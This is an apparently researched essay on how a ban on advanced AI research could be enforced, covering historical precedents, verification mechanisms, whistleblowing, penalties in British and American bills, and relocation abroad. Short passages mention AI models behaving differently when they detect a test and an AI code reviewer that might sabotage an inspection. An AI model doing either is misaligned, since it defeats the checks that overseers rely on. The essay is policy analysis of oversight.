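Private groups have been much less successful than states at making biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect with science graduates among its members, tried to make anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s. It released anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 but harmed nobody, partly because it had grown a strain used in animal vaccines. Its members lacked practical skills that biologists usually learn from one another. This gives some reason to think a ban could work by keeping experts away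 from covert projects, but less reason in the case of AI, where a group can copy working code.

### The cases side by side

| Restriction | (a) Open work stopped? | (b) Progress slowed? | (c) Nobody did it? | Who had a motive to violate it | How violations came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Yes | Probably | Yes, as far as anyone knows | A few doctors and a sect seeking attention | No confirmed violations |
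| Heritable genome editing | Yes | Probably | No | A scientist seeking fame, later perhaps companies | A journalist found the trial register, and He announced the births |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | Partly | Unknown | Not attempted | Researchers who valued the results and needed grants | No proven violation, but progress reports and an audit exposed a disputed case |
| Biological weapons | Yes | In some countries | No | States seeking a military advantage or fearing a rival | An accident raised suspicion, and defectors confirmed it |

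The last column is unavoidably biased because it can't include violations that nobody discovered. The real record on (c) may therefore be worse than the table shows.

### Do the precedents carry over to AI?

Supporters of an AI ban use history to answer people who think technology can't be stopped. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists American restrictions on medicines, housing, nuclear power and hairdressing. It adds that a ban on AI research could be narrow enough to let people keep using today's chatbots.

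Most of these examples show only that a government can restrict an industry at home. Drug companies may research almost any medicine, although they need approval to sell it. American rules helped to stall the country's nuclear power industry, but China went on building reactors. These are good precedents if the goal is (a), but they offer little support for (c). The book's argument requires (c), because its authors believe that a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone.

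Scher makes a more modest claim, that the precedents show a research ban to be "only a little crazy", and lists several ways in which AI is different. Private companies do most of the work, the technology is very useful, and many people don't yet regard it as dangerous. There is also far more money involved. When governments agreed to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, the market for them was around $10 billion. Scher contrasts this with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion, but comparing annual sales with the value of a company isn't quite fair. Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025 were about $130 billion, about thirteen times those of the whole CFC market.

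Critics argue that cloning was easy to give up because it promised hardly any profit or military advantage, whereas AI promises both. This is right about cloning and mostly right about embryo editing, but less true of biological weapons, which the Soviet Union wanted enough to employ tens of thousands of people on them. Still, AI looks more tempting than biological weapons, because they are slow and unpredictable, can infect the army using them, and earn nothing in peacetime.

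Scher replies that building superintelligence would be self-destructive, since an uncontrolled system would kill its owners along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat. But Soviet leaders prepared smallpox as a weapon even though an epidemic could have spread to their own country. They presumably thought they could manage the danger, and a government might think the same about AI if its scientists were confident enough.

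Small AI experiments on training methods can cost as little as ordinary laboratory biology. A large training run costs more than EcoHealth's three NIH grants, which came to about $8 million over several years, but a state could easily afford one. A covert AI project could also involve far fewer people who might defect than Biopreparat did.

Whether banned research comes to light depends on what the researcher wants. Someone who hopes for recognition, as He Jiankui did, will reveal the work sooner or later, and enforcers can count on that with many academics. A state laboratory wants secrecy, and it could claim that its chips ran weather models, much as Biopreparat could claim that its tanks held vaccine. A new AI method also leaves no physical evidence like a gene-edited child or an anthrax spill.

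Biopreparat is therefore the closest match overall, mainly because its backers had a strategic motive and could hide the work inside a lawful industry. The gain-of-function pause is a better guide to university laboratories, which depend on grants and must predict what an experiment will produce. None of the cases involves companies like today's large AI companies, which have lawful products, huge revenues and a commercial reason to keep improving the same technology, so there is little direct historical evidence on whether a ban on them would hold.

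The Soviet case also suggests how much a partial slowdown might matter. Suppose a covert AI project stayed hidden for 14 years, as long as Biopreparat did between the start of the treaty and Pasechnik's defection. If better methods cut the computing power it needed for the same result by a factor of three each year, the total reduction would be almost five-million-fold. If the ban had slowed that progress to a tenth of the pace, the reduction would be less than fivefold.

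## How would violations be found and punished?

Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, stayed hidden for years partly because the Biological Weapons Convention, which it violated, gave nobody the right to inspect its sites. Governments enforcing a ban on AI research would need that right, along with informants and penalties. The methods they used on companies might not work on secret laboratories.

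Scher considers three kinds of violator:

- Secret state projects have good security and perhaps their own data centres. The authorities may not know that they exist.
- Established companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, are very good at AI development, but the authorities know about them and they generally obey the law. They could keep selling access to existing models under a ban.
- Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources may break the ban on principle. Scher expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a wholly new approach to AI.

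Scher assumes an international agreement whose members check on one another, but a single government could use most of the same methods at home.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance and groups them by target. The table instead sorts them by what inspectors would need, because a government that restricted only organisations might not have access to chips.

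| What inspectors need | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| No access to chips (20) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown targets; interviews; search warrants; orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; stings; automated code review; resident auditors; monitoring of work devices; signed attestations; registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; record-keeping; tests of AI models; secure workplaces; stopping the spread of AI systems that can do AI research; stopping the spread of methods and data |
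| Help from the chip industry (2) | Monitoring of chip-design software; monitoring of chip factories |
| Access to chips or training runs (6) | Review of training code for new methods; monitoring of what AI systems are asked and answer; review of training data; classification of what chips are doing; limiting chips to approved models; preventing the development of AI systems that can do AI research |

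Twenty of the 28 would therefore be available without hardware control. Four of these, such as teaching researchers the rules, prevent violations but do not detect them. Scher also warns that some of the 28 may turn out undesirable, and several need years of technical work before they could be used.

### Inside a declared company

Suppose a company employs 1,000 engineers to run an existing chatbot, which the ban allows, and a few of them start testing a forbidden training method. The company would already have had to declare itself to inspectors and accept monitoring, because its lawful work is so close to restricted research.

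Scher ranks automated code review highest among the checks on such companies. An AI system would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents. It could report only its conclusion, for example that some code contains a new training algorithm, so human inspectors wouldn't have to see trade secrets. Many programmers already use AI tools to find bugs, and developers could adapt some of these tools for these reviews.

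The AI reviewer would sometimes be wrong. If the engineers submitted 10,000 changes a week and it wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to check 100 harmless changes a week, which is manageable. It would be harder to make sure the company submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewer. Scher adds that the reviewing AI might itself try to sabotage the inspection.

The engineers could also avoid review by working on a personal laptop. To make this harder, inspectors could oversee monitoring software on work devices, or require researchers to work in secure rooms without their phones. Many employers already monitor work computers, but involving outside inspectors would be new.

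Resident auditors could notice things that software misses, such as a team with no clear purpose that uses a lot of computing time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. It limits how long they stay at one plant so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Auditors at AI organisations would need a similar rule and enough technical skill to understand the work.

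Signed attestations would be much cheaper. Five or more employees from different divisions would periodically sign a statement that the company was not doing or planning restricted research. This is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes American chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts. Scher thinks a highly competent violator could easily defeat this check. It would work better alongside whistleblowing, because an employee whose manager wants a false signature has a good reason to report the manager.

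Registering research plans would mainly catch honest mistakes. American researchers already submit studies on people to review boards, and drug companies submit plans for clinical trials to a regulator. Those reviews are slow, but Scher expects software could screen AI research plans much faster.

Inspectors who can see little of the company's work could test its models instead. If the ban has stopped research and large training runs, new models should be little better than old ones, so a sudden improvement would suggest a violation. But developers can't reliably predict what a training run will produce, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A surprising score would therefore justify an investigation but wouldn't be enough to convict the company.

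### Finding a secret project

None of these checks helps with an organisation that hasn't declared itself. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be most effective at finding one.

Intelligence agencies could intercept messages, recruit informants and search financial records for unexplained hiring or chip rentals. Several arms-control treaties since the 1970s have expressly allowed states to monitor one another by satellite and other technical means, and have forbidden them to interfere with that monitoring. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes because it leaves little physical trace.

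Rogue academics should be easier to find, at least if they publish their results or organise events because they believe in the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear activity, and inspectors could search it for banned AI research too. Police could also run stings, for example by pretending to recruit for a covert project or by offering to rent chips from someone who doesn't ask what they are for. Stings would make people trust real recruiters less, but if an officer talked a reluctant student into breaking the law, the case could fail in court.

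Inspectors could interview researchers about what they had done since the ban began. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors a similar right to question staff. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That protects the researcher, but if the country had a secret project, the researcher might not speak freely with a government official in the room.

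Lie detectors would help less than their reputation suggests. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered an example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. The number of AI researchers worth monitoring is similar, so most of those who failed would be innocent. Scher suggests using the results only as a reason to investigate further.

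A search warrant can produce better evidence. Research is difficult, so most researchers write down their ideas and results, and a seized computer may hold months of notes. For an international agreement, Scher suggests warrants from an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which that state has no right to refuse. No member has used this power, so nobody knows whether a state that was violating the treaty would let inspectors in.

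### Paying people to report

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects with their help. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous, and the law protects them from retaliation by their employers.

Scher sees this as a direct model for AI. If an AI company paid a £1 billion fine, the informant would receive £100 million to £300 million, which could compete with the salaries of all but the best-paid researchers.

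Paying informants a percentage of the fine works badly when the violator is a rogue academic with little money, or a secret state laboratory that its own government won't fine. A fixed reward would suit both cases better, and for a state project another country would have to pay it. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, since a scientist might stay silent to protect relatives.

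Large rewards also attract worthless tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. An AI authority would need staff who could tell tips about real secret projects from baseless ones sent by people with a grudge against a former employer.

ControlAI's draft of the British bill doesn't mention rewards. It would create secure, anonymous channels for reporting violations and make retaliation a crime. People who reported in good faith and had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation would have immunity from prosecution. This immunity matters because the people who know most about a violation have usually taken part in it. But a researcher who willingly joined a secret project and later regretted it might not qualify. A separate scheme would reduce their liability if they gave useful information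 about someone else's offence before investigators reached them.

Some AI staff would probably report violations without a reward. The Los Angeles Times reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". But a secret project would try not to hire people with such views.

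### How many people can keep a secret?

Suppose each of *n* insiders has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. Each has a 99% chance of staying silent, so the chance that at least one person reports is:

1 − (0.99)*ⁿ*

This gives about a 5% chance per year that someone reports a project of 5 people, rising to 63% for 100 people and 99% for 500. A five-person project would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years without a report.

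The assumption of independence is doubtful. Colleagues on a secret project have passed the same security checks, often share the same beliefs and fear the same punishment. If one of them would never report the project, the others are probably less likely to report it.

Suppose that half of all secret projects choose their staff so carefully that nobody would ever report, and that in the other half, each person has a 2% chance of reporting each year. The average is still 1%, but the results for larger projects are very different.

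| Insiders | Chance of a report in a year, if independent | Chance if half of projects are completely loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% |

In the second case, adding staff can never raise the chance above 50%. But an accident might alarm the whole team at once, or one resignation might encourage others to speak.

The 1% rate is only an illustration and may be far too high for a state project. If just 300 of Biopreparat's staff had understood its purpose, a 1% rate would have produced about three reports a year, yet 14 years passed before Pasechnik defected. At 0.1%, a project of 500 people would have about a 39% chance of at least one report in a given year. Many insiders may also know too little to report anything useful, and a useful report only helps if someone outside believes it.

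Leaders can try to get more insiders to report violations. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to tell him about any activities outside the agency's legal charter, and they produced almost 700 pages of material. Scher suggests that world leaders should similarly tell their officials that joining a covert AI project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. This would be easy to do, but it would work only if the leaders meant it.

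### Why secret data centres are the hardest problem

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge for verification. A covert project could use one to test new methods, or to run unmonitored AI systems that come up with research ideas and write the code for experiments.

For now, investigators can also look for the human experts that most AI research needs. Once AI systems can replace those experts, a covert project might employ five people instead of 500. On the assumptions above, the chance that someone reports it in a given year would then fall from 99% to 5%. Investigators would have to find the building, which nobody can reliably do for clusters below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

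Several of the chip-based mechanisms would help with data centres that inspectors already know about. Inspectors could use software to monitor a chip's power use and memory traffic for signs of a forbidden experiment, much as cloud companies detect customers who secretly mine cryptocurrency. AI companies could also screen what users ask their models, as many already do for other kinds of misuse. But running a model takes few chips, so this screening would have to cover almost every cluster in the world to give much confidence.

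One of these checks, code review, would also limit what a hidden cluster could achieve. Suppose a covert team finds a better training method on 100 hidden chips. To benefit fully, the team needs a much larger cluster, and most of those would be monitored. Inspectors who reviewed the code for every training run there could look for methods that nobody had published or declared, so the team would have to use its method only on hidden chips. This wouldn't stop a state that had hidden a large data centre, but it would make cheating harder. The review also depends on hardware control, so a ban on organisations alone couldn't provide it.

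The next table compares the main checks that need no access to chips. The ratings are rough judgements based on how each check works.

| Check | Secret state project | Established company | Rogue academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid whistleblowing | Best chance, if many people know | Strong | Weak if they work alone |
| Interviews | Weak, since the state can coach its staff | Fairly strong | Useful once someone suspects them |
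| Search warrants | Only if the state lets inspectors in | Strong | Strong once someone suspects them |
| Resident auditors | None | Strong | None |
| Signed attestations | None | Moderate | None |
| Registration of research plans | None | Catches mistakes | Catches mistakes |
| Automated code review | None | Strong, if it covers all the code | Only if their university is under monitoring |

Enforcement would therefore work best on companies. For a secret state project, almost everything depends on informants and spies.

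### Penalties in the two bills

Under both the British and American bills, individuals could face long prison sentences, and companies could lose their business or a large part of their revenue.

Under ControlAI's draft, an individual could go to prison for life for developing superintelligence, recklessly risking its development, or intentionally working on automated AI research. The judge would have to consider how senior the offender was, what they did to prevent the risk and whether they cooperated with investigators.

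An organisation would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is greater. The 10% limit would apply to organisations with a turnover above £180 million. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum would be £1 billion. If the company continued the violation, the court could add up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about £1.4 million, for each further day.

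Fines based on turnover are a weak threat to a laboratory that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, for example, would have faced a maximum fine of £18 million for a single offence when it started. However, each day of continued work counts as another offence under the draft, which could multiply the fine.

Forfeiture would hurt that laboratory much more. After a conviction, the court would have to confiscate the hardware, models, data, code and research records connected with the offence, along with any copies. It would then have to order them destroyed, unless investigators needed them as evidence. A laboratory with 10,000 H100s could lose about $310 million of equipment. Destroying the chips is straightforward, but nobody could be sure that an employee hadn't kept a copy of the model.

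The draft sets milder penalties for lesser offences. Someone who obstructs an inspector or hides required information could go to prison for up to two years. Suppliers that fail to keep proper records of who gets their computing power would face civil fines.

A person partly responsible for someone else's offence would have to show, to escape conviction, that they didn't intend to take part, couldn't reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An electrician who wired a secret laboratory could probably prove the first two. The third would be harder to prove, because it is unclear what steps an electrician should take.

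Home Office ministers could act before a trial. They could issue a suspension notice ordering a company to stop an activity that they reasonably believed was illegal and might contribute to superintelligence. They could also issue an emergency direction, even to a company that had broken no rule, if one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level of skill. The direction would last up to six months, and ministers could renew it after explaining why to Parliament.

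The American bill would imprison individuals for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, the sentences would apply to company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law, so a junior engineer at a large company might not face them.

According to the sponsors' summary, companies could also face the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) defines this as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. Tom's Guide describes a company losing its authorisation to operate and forfeiting the assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. The Tom's Guide version sounds milder for a company like Google, which could lose its AI division and keep its search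 engine.

Some offences under the American bill would be much easier to prove than others. The temporary pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary (described in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Stan, 2026). A prosecutor could use a data centre's records to prove that a system reached that threshold. Proving that a system exceeded humans in most domains would require expert witnesses, who would probably disagree.

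In September more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government didn't change its position (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

### Would long sentences deter anyone?

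The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research on punishment in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He concluded that the chance of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment, and that making long sentences longer adds little deterrence.

One of the clearer tests of whether longer sentences deter crime comes from Florida, where David Lee and Justin McCrary studied young offenders around their 18th birthdays. At 18 they moved from juvenile to adult courts, where they could expect much longer sentences, but their rate of offending barely fell.

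A 5% chance of 20 years in prison and a 50% chance of two years both average one year. Nagin's evidence suggests that the second would deter more people. Someone who thinks they have a 95% chance of escaping punishment may not think seriously about the sentence, and the last ten years of a long sentence feel very distant.

Most of this evidence is about ordinary crime, such as theft and assault, so it may not fully apply to AI companies. Executives plan years ahead and have lawyers who tell them the penalties. They also have more to lose from an arrest, which could end a career before any trial, so detection is a strong deterrent even when the sentence is short.

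For a company, the size of a fine matters too. Suppose a company expects to gain £5 billion from forbidden research and thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed £50 billion to make the research a bad bet. If the chance were 50%, a fine of just over £10 billion would be enough.

Very severe penalties can also make detection and conviction less likely. A researcher may hesitate to report a friend who could go to prison for life. In eighteenth-century England, where many thefts carried the death penalty, juries often undervalued the stolen goods to spare the thief.

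Forced dissolution has a similar problem because it punishes every employee. In 2002 an American jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over the collapse of Enron, an energy company. The firm fell apart, and most of its 28,000 American staff had to find other jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Prosecutors have since often preferred to settle with large companies, and they might do the same with an AI company that employed tens of thousands of people and ran services that millions used.

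Letting violators report themselves makes detection more likely. In 1993 the US Justice Department promised immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, if investigators didn't already know about the cartel. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month, partly because each member had to worry that another would confess first. ControlAI's draft would reduce liability for informants, which could create similar distrust within a covert AI project. It would also protect people who report accidents, provided they had taken the required precautions.

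The hardest people to deter are those who think superintelligence would change everything. A founder who expects it to cure every disease within two years may not care about a trial in three years, and may hope that a grateful public would demand a pardon. Suspension notices and equipment seizures would be more useful against such a founder, because they stop the work whether or not the founder fears prison. So spending money on inspectors and informants would probably do more to stop the work than raising the maximum sentence from 20 years to life.

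### Surveillance and selective prosecution

Scher warns that, in the hands of bad actors, the powers that make detection likely could also enable political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that inspections could leak secrets.

The most intrusive of the 28 mechanisms would affect people who have never done AI research. Software would screen what ordinary users asked an AI system, including questions about their health, marriages and politics, to check that nobody was using it for forbidden work. A government could later use the same software to look for something else.

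Vague definitions make selective prosecution easier. If improving a model's programming skills might count as reckless, most AI companies will have done something a prosecutor could charge. A government could then prosecute a company whose owner had criticised it and leave a friendlier one alone.

The China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in 2018 to fight economic espionage, is a recent example of how this can affect scientists. Prosecutors charged a number of academics, many of Chinese descent and often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions. Several cases collapsed, including that of Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, whose charges were all dropped a year after his arrest. The department ended the programme in 2022. In a later survey of American scientists of Chinese descent, Yu Xie and colleagues found that many were afraid to do research or apply for federal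 grants. An AI ban would involve many researchers with foreign backgrounds and could easily have similar effects.

Supporters reply that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology, as they did with chemical weapons. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that one more ban would hardly change the power of the state, and that nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. It adds that the proposed treaties would stop governments from building superintelligence too.

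The same page argues that a ban needn't be very invasive if it starts now, because the most advanced AI still takes a huge number of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. If research continues for another ten years, serious AI development might become possible on a laptop, and enforcing a ban would then require watching far more people.

This is a good argument for acting early on large training runs, but it works less well for small experiments on training methods, because catching all of those would already require a government to watch small groups quite closely. A government could instead accept that it will miss most small experiments and concentrate on companies, informants and large clusters. That would protect privacy better but let more research continue.

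Scher's main safeguard is to have software do the screening and pass a case to a person only when it finds something suspicious, so inspectors would read few private messages or trade secrets. Whistleblowing is even less intrusive, since it relies on people who already know about the violation.

Under ControlAI's draft, officials could use the information they collected only to carry out their duties under the Act or to investigate offences against it, so they couldn't pass it to the tax office. Inspectors couldn't use their powers to enter private homes, and they would have to consider the need to protect legally privileged material and avoid disrupting lawful work. The rule about homes would also protect a volunteer with eight chips in the garage, unless the police got an ordinary search warrant.

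The draft is weaker on independent oversight. A minister could authorise an inspection of business premises, including a newspaper's office, without a judge's approval. During a visit, inspectors could test an AI system and forbid the company to watch the test or keep the detailed results. This secrecy stops companies from training their models to pass the test, but it also makes a mistaken result hard to challenge. The draft doesn't create a right of appeal against a suspension notice, so a company would have to ask a court for judicial review, which mainly considers whether the minister acted lawfully. Requiring a judge's approval for inspections and allowing a quick appeal against notices would fix much of this, though it would slow enforcement somewhat.

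The prohibitions would apply to the British government as well as to companies, but the Home Secretary would be responsible for enforcing them and is unlikely to send inspectors into a secret government laboratory. The draft allows the Home Secretary to delegate enforcement to another public authority, which could be more independent, but the Home Secretary would stay responsible for its work and could still use the same powers. An inspectorate that answered directly to Parliament would be more likely to investigate the government.

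## Could organisations escape by moving abroad?

If the United States banned some AI research and other countries did not, a company might try to continue the work abroad. The biggest companies would find it very hard to leave if the government objected. A small laboratory would find it much easier, because it would have almost nothing to move.

The case that the big companies are stuck comes from Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 post from an AI safety organisation. It has five premises:

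1. A company that wants to be free of American control must move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, which includes its model weights. If it goes on renting American data centres, the government can still shut it down.
2. The president can block most of this under existing law. Taking chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company keeps them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law behind most American sanctions, allows the president to freeze property and stop payments.
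3. Nobody could move a company like this in secret. Hundreds or thousands of staff would have to know. Smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, and a frontier company would need to move millions.
4. A company that left its assets behind would lose its position in the industry.
5. The government would want to stop the company, and so would most of Congress and the public.

If all five premises hold, companies can't bargain against regulation by threatening to leave. The argument is strong for a whole company that tries to leave at once against the president's wishes, but weaker for parts of companies and small groups. A ban would also change some of the premises.

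### Chips and money

Current export rules would generally let a company ship its H100s to Canada without a licence, so the president would have to extend the rules to allies to prevent this. That could happen within days, which is faster than anyone could empty a large data centre.

The United States can also stop a company from buying replacements. In 2020 it required foreign factories that used American technology to get a licence before making chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, and Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. By 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China. But it had the support of a large state and a domestic chip industry, which an American AI company that moved to Canada would not have.

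Money would be another problem. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* thought it was the main one, citing venture investment of $340 billion in the United States in 2025 and $58 billion in Europe. Redwood Research adds that any bank wanting to do business in the United States would have to refuse a company under sanctions, which would make it hard even to pay salaries.

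To use IEEPA, however, the president must declare a national emergency over a threat that comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the country (U.S. Code, 2011). A Californian company's decision to leave is a domestic event, so the president would probably describe the threat as foreign control of the technology. Judges rarely question such declarations. To freeze property, the president must also show some foreign interest in it. Redwood Research expects this to be easy, since a company can hardly move abroad without dealing with foreigners.

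The fourth premise, about the company's position, depends on its American rivals continuing their research. Under a ban, they would have to stop too, so a company that left with a tenth of its chips would be choosing between slow research abroad and none at all. Leaving therefore looks more attractive under a ban than in Redwood Research's general case.

### Weights and ideas

A model is easier to move abroad than the chips it runs on. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone.

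Redwood Research counts model weights among the things that IEEPA could keep in the country. But according to the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, the law gives the president no power over the export of "information or informational materials" in any format, including publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. Courts have read this exemption broadly. In *Kalantari v. NITV* (2003), a federal appeals court held that a distributor could acquire exclusive American rights to Iranian films despite the embargo on Iran. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on the same exemption when they stopped President Trump from using IEEPA to ban TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app.

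It is unclear whether a file of weights counts as informational material. A company's lawyers would say that it is purely information. The government could answer that people use a model to do work, like a machine, rather than read it. It could also point to the Treasury's sanctions rules, which generally don't protect works that are unfinished when the deal is made, so a model still in training might get no protection.

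The exemption also has an exception for materials that export law already controls on certain grounds. But the exception refers to two sections of an older export law that Congress repealed in 2018, so a court would have to decide how much of it still applies.

Export law is probably the safer tool, because IEEPA's exemption doesn't limit it. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most capable closed models, in a rule that also required some companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later. A commenter on the LessWrong post believed that weights currently have no export restrictions. A government planning a ban would want to restore such controls first.

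Even then, a company could publish its weights on the open internet and download them in another country, since export rules largely exempt published software. The company would lose its exclusive use of the model, but a founder who cared mainly about the research might accept that. To prevent this, the ban would have to make releasing the weights an offence.

### Leaving a little at a time

Many AI companies already have offices abroad, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Google could give a forbidden project to the London staff without moving any chips. Redwood Research expects even a gradual departure from the United States to provoke the government, and thinks a company would struggle to free itself from American banks and cloud providers. But a company would need to do that only if the ban also covered its work abroad. Otherwise, Google could stay in the United States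 and move just the project.

A ban would therefore have to cover foreign subsidiaries, and American staff wherever they work, as the rule on Chinese chip companies does. It should also cover payments to outside laboratories, because a company could otherwise pay a foreign university to do the research. The dispute over the Wuhan grant suggests that American funders can check little of the work they pay for abroad.

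Individuals are harder to stop from leaving, and Redwood Research concedes that its measures probably wouldn't prevent them from going abroad with their own money. IEEPA exempts ordinary travel, including personal baggage and living expenses. It also exempts personal communication that transfers nothing of value, so a researcher in Paris could probably phone a former colleague for advice.

Redwood Research thinks that researchers' knowledge alone is probably not enough to compete with companies that still have their chips and code. Two start-ups suggest that it can be enough, at least when money is available. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and released a competitive model, Claude, in March 2023. Three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, raised €105 million within weeks, and by December had released a model about as good as the one behind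 the original ChatGPT, which was then a year old. Both companies could freely buy or rent American chips, and Anthropic had American investors, but a group fleeing a ban might not have access to either.

When a commenter raised Mistral, the Redwood author replied that a mass departure would be easier to act against than the few departures happening now. The action would probably be a rule for U.S. persons, because a democracy can't easily stop its citizens from emigrating. That rule would miss many important researchers. By one 2022 count, well under half of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States. Researchers on temporary visas could go home and work there without breaking the rule, which would cover only citizens and permanent residents.

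### Would the government want to keep them?

Redwood Research supports the fifth premise with evidence from governments that want more AI. It cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls dominance in AI a national security imperative, and the US government's purchase of a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel. A government that had banned the research would have different motives.

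If the government believed that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, it would have an even stronger motive to stop companies from moving abroad, because a company that carried on in Dubai would be just as dangerous. But if voters had demanded the ban because they were worried about jobs or electricity bills, the government might be glad to see the companies go.

Congress and the president might also disagree. Congress would pass the ban, but under export controls and IEEPA the president decides whether to act. A president who had signed the ban reluctantly could let a company move to a friendly country and claim to have kept it out of Chinese hands. A commenter offered the current administration's fairly relaxed approach to selling chips to China as evidence against the argument. The author accepted this as weak evidence, but replied that chip sales keep the profits in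 the United States, while a company's departure wouldn't. The ban itself should forbid transferring restricted research, weights and equipment abroad, so that blocking an exit doesn't depend on the president's view of AI.

Bills spend months in committee, so a company that expects a ban to pass can start moving abroad while that is still legal. The restrictions on transfers would work best if they took effect before the ban.

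### Could Britain hold its companies?

British ministers have several comparable powers. The Export Control Act 2002 lets them restrict exports of goods and transfers of technology, including by email. The Act protects communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, but ministers may override that protection where necessary.

The British government can use the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to stop someone from acquiring a company or an asset, including intellectual property. In July 2022 it used the Act to prevent the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to a Chinese company. The Act has applied even to reorganisations within one corporate group, so it might also apply if a laboratory transferred its methods to a foreign subsidiary.

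Britain can also freeze assets, but usually on narrower grounds than the American president can. In October 2008, when the Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed, the Treasury froze its British assets under an anti-terrorism law. That law applies only when a foreign government or someone living abroad threatens the economy or people's lives or property, so it would be awkward to use against a British company that just wanted to leave.

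The bigger difference is what a company would lose by leaving. Britain doesn't control the supply of Nvidia's chips, and a bank in Singapore can manage without British customers much more easily than without dollars. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is in California, as is much of the group's computing power. Alphabet could close DeepMind's London office and offer the researchers jobs in Mountain View. British law could punish work done in Britain, but ministers could do little to stop the same people from doing it elsewhere. A smaller country with no large AI companies of its own could do even less.

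### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China has already driven out one industry that ran on specialised computers, Bitcoin mining. Miners' computers make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the network pays whoever finds an answer. Researchers measure the industry's size by its hashrate, the number of guesses made each second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses each second.

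China's share of the world's bitcoin hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*). So the industry was already spreading to other countries before China banned mining in June 2021. World hashrate then dropped by 38% in a month (Rauchs, 2021, *Geographic shift*), and China's reported share fell to zero in July.

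The machines soon started up elsewhere. Between April and August 2021, the American share of Bitcoin mining rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. The world total fell to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June. By 21 December it had recovered to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a new record, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

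Some miners never left China. The country's reported share of mining jumped from zero in August to 22.3% in September. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month, so the Cambridge researchers think many miners had kept operating throughout and used foreign internet connections to hide their location. Others hid by spreading small operations over many places and using electricity from outside the public grid.

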